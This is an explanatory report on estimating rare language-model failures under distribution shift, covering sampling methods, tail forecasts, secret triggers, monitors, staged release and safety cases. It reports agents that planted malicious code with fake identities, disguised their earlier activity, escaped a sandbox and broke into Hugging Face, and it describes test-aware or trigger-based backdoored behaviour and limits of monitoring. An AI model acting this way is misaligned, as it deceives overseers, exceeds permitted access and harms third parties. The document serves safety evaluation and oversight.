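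Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample every token from the original model instead of the variant. Their software generates many responses in parallel and pauses at set points to group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies responses in the groups that seem more likely to fail, drops some from the crowded groups, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

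Suppose the software starts 100 responses, each with a weight of 0.01. At the first pause, 98 look ordinary and two look suspicious. The software continues with 50 of each kind. Each ordinary response now has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and each suspicious one has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If five of the suspicious responses end in failure and none of the ordinary ones do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. With 100 complete responses from ordinary sampling, the smallest estimate above zero would be 0.01.

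Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the software forms the groups. Poor grouping makes it less accurate, but not as much as a poor variant does. In the example, a fault that arises only in ordinary-looking responses still has 50 chances to appear, down from 98, whereas a variant might almost never produce it. The developer can also reuse the same responses after changing the definition of failure, although a variant chosen for one kind of failure may rarely produce another.

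The result is again an estimate, not a bound. If none of the 100 responses starts to become dangerous, the software has nothing to copy and may report a failure probability of zero. Copies also share their opening text, so 50 suspicious responses that continue from only two openings provide less information than 50 independent ones.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Similar prompts may have very different failure probabilities. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to get past safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would respond harmfully with probability 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. For the worst of its 25 rewordings, the estimate was 0.28. A developer therefore also needs to estimate the highest failure probability among the many prompts that users will send.

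In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton use importance sampling over prompts to estimate how often a random prompt makes a given token the model's most probable next token. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the failure probability q for each prompt in a sample, then extrapolate from the largest values to a much larger number of prompts.

They rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, which shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach a few standard shapes. They first convert each q into a score, s = −ln(−ln q), which rises with q. They then assume that the scores have the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of those standard shapes. Far enough into the tail, this gives a straight line:

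ln Pr[score > s] = b − a × s

The software finds a and b by fitting a line to the largest scores in the sample. To forecast the value qₙ that one prompt in n will exceed, it sets the probability on the left to 1/n and solves for q:

−ln qₙ = e^(−b/a) × n^(−1/a)

The left side therefore shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if one prompt in 100 has a q above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a q above 10⁻⁶, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter, it will be 4.5 for one prompt in 10,000 and about 3.4 for one in 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴, 400 times the value for one in 1,000.

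Extrapolation magnifies small errors in the sample. If the value for one prompt in 1,000 were about three times higher, at 10⁻⁵·⁵, the forecast for one in 100,000 would be six times higher, about 2.5 × 10⁻³.

When Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the measured value. That accuracy is good for a hundredfold extrapolation, but the forecasts are not bounds, and even a tenfold error could matter when a developer is deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

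Even when the fitted line is exactly right, the forecast tends to be slightly lower than the largest q in actual use. The formula gives the value that one prompt in n exceeds, and the chance that at least one of n random prompts exceeds it is about 63%. In the example with 100,000 prompts, the typical largest value would be about 6 × 10⁻⁴, compared with a forecast of 4 × 10⁻⁴.

A rare type of prompt that behaves differently from the rest can cause a much larger underestimate. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak that works half the time. A sample of 900 prompts has a 91% chance of containing no such jailbreaks, in which case the fitted line would not reflect them, but 90,000 prompts would include about nine. As with importance sampling, nothing in the sample shows what is missing. The forecast also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the sample.

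The estimates of q for individual prompts can also be too low. Angell and colleagues explain that, because repeated sampling took a lot of compute, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed, hand-written harmful response in place of the probability of any harmful response. If that response is a violation, its probability is a lower limit on q, and q may be much higher because there are so many other ways to word the response.

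Angell and colleagues replaced this stand-in with their importance-sampling estimates. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to estimate F(τ), the share of prompts whose q is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is then

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The predictions closely matched the results for the other 70%. But the test was easy because the researchers split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the second group also had rewordings in the first. A forecast for requests on new subjects would probably be less accurate.

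## When deployment inputs differ from test inputs

Confidence bounds and extreme-value forecasts apply only to the distribution that the test inputs came from. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test can reduce the mismatch with deployment but cannot account for changes over time. The Seldonian framework, which Chittepu and colleagues call robust because the developer does not need to know the distribution, still requires samples from it, and a team that tests a model in March cannot sample the prompts that users will send in June.

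### How far an old bound carries over

Let T(x) be the probability of input x during testing and D(x) its probability in deployment. Each input contributes its probability times q(x), its per-prompt failure probability, to the overall failure probability. If no input becomes more than w times as frequent, so that D(x) ≤ w × T(x) for every x, then no contribution grows more than w-fold:

failure probability in deployment ≤ w × failure probability in testing

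When w = 1,000, a limit of 10⁻⁶ on the failure rate in testing becomes 10⁻³ in deployment. To promise a failure rate of at most 0.1% despite such a shift, a developer needs about 3 million tests without a failure instead of 2,995. For the prompt x* that somebody posted on a forum, w was 10 million. Multiplying 10⁻⁶ by this w gives a limit of 10, which guarantees nothing because a failure rate can't exceed 1.

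Another bound uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs:

failure probability in deployment ≤ failure probability in testing + total variation distance

If the distributions differ by 0.01, a limit of 10⁻⁶ becomes 0.010001. Nearly all of the new limit comes from that difference, so running a thousand times as many tests would barely change it.

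Both bounds allow for the worst case, in which all the added probability goes to inputs on which the network fails. If 1% of the traffic is new but the network fails on it no more often than on the rest, the failure probability does not rise. The old tests can't show whether the network fails more often on the new traffic.

A developer can combine the two ideas. If a share η of deployment inputs is of a new kind, and no other input is more than w times as frequent as in testing, the failure probability is at most η + w × p, where p is the limit for test inputs. With η = 0.01%, w = 20 and p = 10⁻⁶, the limit for deployment inputs is 0.012%.

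### Why nobody knows the ratio

To use the first bound, a developer must know that D(x)/T(x) is at most w for every input. Counting can't establish this for text, because most long prompts appear at most once in any log. If a prompt appears three times in a million deployment prompts and never in a million test prompts, the true ratio could be 2, 2,000 or infinity.

Grouping prompts into categories makes counting possible, but it hides changes within each category. Questions about code might make up 20% of traffic both before and after release, giving a ratio of 1, while one jailbreak within that category becomes a million times as frequent. Changes in wording can matter just as much. In the example from Angell and colleagues, a harmless rewording raised the estimated failure probability by a factor of about two million.

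The ratio is infinite for any input that had no chance of appearing in the tests. New kinds of input arrive whenever a service adds a language, accepts a new file format or connects to another company's software. Even if the software only adds today's date to every prompt, no deployment prompt is identical to any test prompt, so w is infinite and the total variation distance is 1. The developer then has to make an assumption about the model rather than the traffic, namely that the date doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

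A classifier can sometimes show that a shift has occurred. Suppose it is given an equal mix of test and deployment prompts and correctly identifies the source of 60% of them. The total variation distance between the two distributions must then be at least 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. If the classifier does no better than chance, the distributions may still differ in ways it did not detect.

### Adversaries and secret triggers

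Users change the input distribution unintentionally, but an attacker looks for inputs that make the network fail. If an attacker drew 10,000 prompts from the test distribution, and the failure probability were 10⁻⁶, the chance of even one success would be at most 1%. But a real attacker reads each refusal and adjusts the next prompt. In their misuse forecasts, Jones and colleagues considered "non-adaptive" adversaries, who don't learn this way, and simulated them by having a language model write requests from a fixed instruction.

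Random testing can reveal very little about an attacker's chances of causing a violation. In an extreme case, a chatbot violates its constraint only if the prompt contains a secret string of 10 tokens. An attacker who knows the string can cause a violation every time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, however, a random 10-token string matches with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, so a machine that tried a billion strings a second for a century would have a chance of about 3 × 10⁻³² of finding it.

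The methods for estimating rare failures don't help here, because a string with nine correct tokens has no more effect than one with none. If each correctly placed token changed the output slightly, an attacker could find the string one token at a time, in at most a million tries. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, someone can give a model triggers that nobody could feasibly find by querying it.

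Accidental weaknesses are usually easier to find, since a prompt that nearly works often raises the failure probability a little, which the attacker can build on. But a trigger can also be something ordinary that all the tests lack. A model that misbehaves only after a certain date would pass every test run before that date. A model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test could fail on every real request despite passing every test.

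Guarantees that cover every input in a set, such as VALID's limit on a particular response, do not have this weakness because they do not depend on how often each input occurs.

### Agents change their own inputs

One person's question to a chatbot usually has little effect on the next person's, but an agent's inputs depend on what it has just done, since it reads the files it opened and the replies to messages it sent. Retraining an agent therefore changes its inputs as well as its responses to them, so test inputs recorded with the old version may not represent those the new version will receive.

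An agent's errors can also lead it into situations it wasn't tested in. If an agent has a 0.1% chance at each step of doing something that leads to an untested situation, about 18% of 200-step runs will reach one. A bound measured only in tested situations does not cover what the agent does after that.

*Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026, describes such a case. AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, had asked agents to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. One agent instead tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The agent faced this challenge only because of its own earlier actions.

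AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 runs. The Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15% for the underlying rate. The rate differed greatly between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 10% to 36% |
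| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.1% to 15% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 4% to 15% |

The combined figure therefore depends on how many runs each model happened to get. It would probably have been higher with more runs of Mythos 5.

The intervals also assume that the runs were independent, which they were not. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and other materials, and later agents found and used them. AISI attributes most of the 19 unsanctioned actions to a single sustained line of activity by one agent. The intervals are therefore too narrow.

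Even a correct interval would not apply to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the task to solve the challenge. AISI says the models are not commercially available in those configurations. In the first bound, w is infinite because the tests included no tax questions or holiday plans. The rate in ordinary use is probably far below 4%, but the 122 runs do not prove any upper limit on it.

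### Reweighting old tests

If the frequencies of inputs change in deployment but no new kinds of input appear, a developer can correct the old test results by reweighting them. Each test on an input x gets the weight D(x)/T(x), where D(x) and T(x) are the probabilities of x in deployment and in testing. This is importance sampling applied to prompts instead of responses.

Suppose half the test prompts were about code and half about medicine, and the model failed on 0.2% of the code prompts and 1% of the medical prompts. Its overall failure rate in testing was 0.6%. If 90% of deployment prompts are medical and 10% are about code, each medical test prompt gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each code test prompt a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The corrected failure rate is 0.92%.

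Large weights make the tests less informative. Even when w is 10, the simple bound requires about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that the failure rate in deployment is at most 0.1%.

Reweighting also cannot make up for missing tests. The tests must give some probability to every prompt that can arrive in deployment, just as Angell and colleagues' estimates require the unsafe variant to give some probability to every response that the original model can give. The correction also assumes that the mix of prompts within each category stays the same, so it would miss a new jailbreak among the medical questions.

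The weights usually come from a beta test or a sample of live traffic. A developer can therefore use reweighting to detect a problem before full release if beta users already send the new mix of inputs. Otherwise, the developer can make the correction only after the traffic has changed.

### Monitoring that remains valid as data arrive

A developer can keep testing after release by sending a random sample of live responses to a judge. An ordinary confidence bound does not suit this purpose because it requires the developer to fix the number of tests in advance.

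Sequential tests avoid this problem by keeping a running score. Suppose the developer wants to detect a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 1%. The score starts at 1 and changes after each response:

- After a violation, the software multiplies the score by 0.01/0.001 = 10.
- After an acceptable response, it multiplies the score by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991.

If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the expected multiplier is 0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991 = 1, so the score does not rise on average. At lower rates, it falls on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. A developer who sets an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm, even if they check the score after every response.

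This version reacts slowly to a late change. After 10,000 acceptable responses in a row, the score is about 10⁻³⁹ and would take thousands of responses at the higher failure rate to recover. The software can instead reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. False alarms will then happen eventually, so the developer needs a higher threshold. With a threshold of one million, false alarms are at least a million sampled responses apart on average, and the software detects a jump in the failure rate to 1% after about 1,000 sampled responses.

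A lot of harm can occur while a judge checks those 1,000 responses. If a service answers a billion queries a day and the judge checks 10,000 of them, the alarm takes more than two hours. By then the service has given about 100 million responses, a million of them violations. Sampling is almost useless for rarer failures. If the rate rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the judge will check one violation every 100 days on average, while users receive a thousand a day.

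For agents, developers also use monitors intended to stop individual runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system in which classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which read the agent's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

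OpenAI's own results, reported in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, suggest that such monitoring can be fast enough. When a model reached the internet during training in September 2026, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also ran the new system on records from July, when its agents had escaped a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. However, OpenAI already knew what had happened in July, so this test is weak evidence that the system would detect a new kind of attack.

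AISI had no monitor designed to watch its evaluation as it ran. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but general security software did not flag it until 28 July, when the software detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

### Staged release

A developer can limit the damage from an unforeseen shift by expanding a model's users or access in stages. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is about 0.3%. At that probability, a next stage of 10,000 uses would produce about 30 failures before the next review. The same figure applies to each further tenfold increase if the previous stage had no failures. If the developer instead went from 1,000 uses directly to a million users, and each used the model once, there could be about 3,000 failures.

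Results from one stage of a release apply to the next only if the new users resemble the earlier ones, and early users may be more careful or more technical than the public. An attacker who knows of a weakness can also wait to exploit it until the model is widely available. Staged release works best for catching frequent failures that people notice quickly, and it gives little warning of harms that take longer to appear than a stage lasts.

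OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research in sandboxes, use by employees, and release to outside customers. A model needs a safety review before each move. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. This protects outsiders during training, but a model may then first encounter the live internet in a later stage, when it has more freedom. Reviewers have to approve each move into conditions that the previous stage did not fully reproduce.

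The same approach can apply to training. Help Net Security reported that in August OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones. Internal testing also led the company to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a newspaper interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to press ahead without permission. Such faults occur often enough to show up in tests, but a fault that appears only in response to a secret trigger would go undetected at every stage.

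### Safety cases

The decision to move to the next stage depends on several kinds of evidence, which a developer can combine in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

A safety case argues that a system is safe "in a given context", and distribution shift can change that context. A safety case for a chatbot might claim that fewer than one response in 1,000 will be harmful, and cite 2,995 tests that produced no harmful responses. It should also state that the tests represent expected traffic, give the evidence for this, and say what change would invalidate the claim. If the developer later connects the chatbot to a web browser, a reviewer can see that the old tests no longer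 support the claim.

AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it says it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. A safety case with written assumptions could have required a new decision for each new model. It would not have detected the attack in progress, and it could have helped only if its writers had identified internet access as an assumption.

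On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" but acknowledged is hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

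The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the accompanying guidelines. Developers should:

- track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress
- attack their own sandboxes using partly trained versions of the model
- keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter
- run live monitoring that alerts a person and automatically pauses a run before it causes harm

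The first guideline addresses models that behave differently when tested, although a tracker can miss cases where a model recognizes a test without revealing it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they leave out use by employees and customers, where inputs are likely to differ most from the tests. The AI commentator thezvi doubted that the plan would be enough but thought that carrying it out fully would be a large improvement on current practice.

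By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In December, its leaders proposed that all companies be required to show adequate safeguards before a model passes a set capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they suggested that the criteria for the first threshold focus on whether people can monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as capabilities grow. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.
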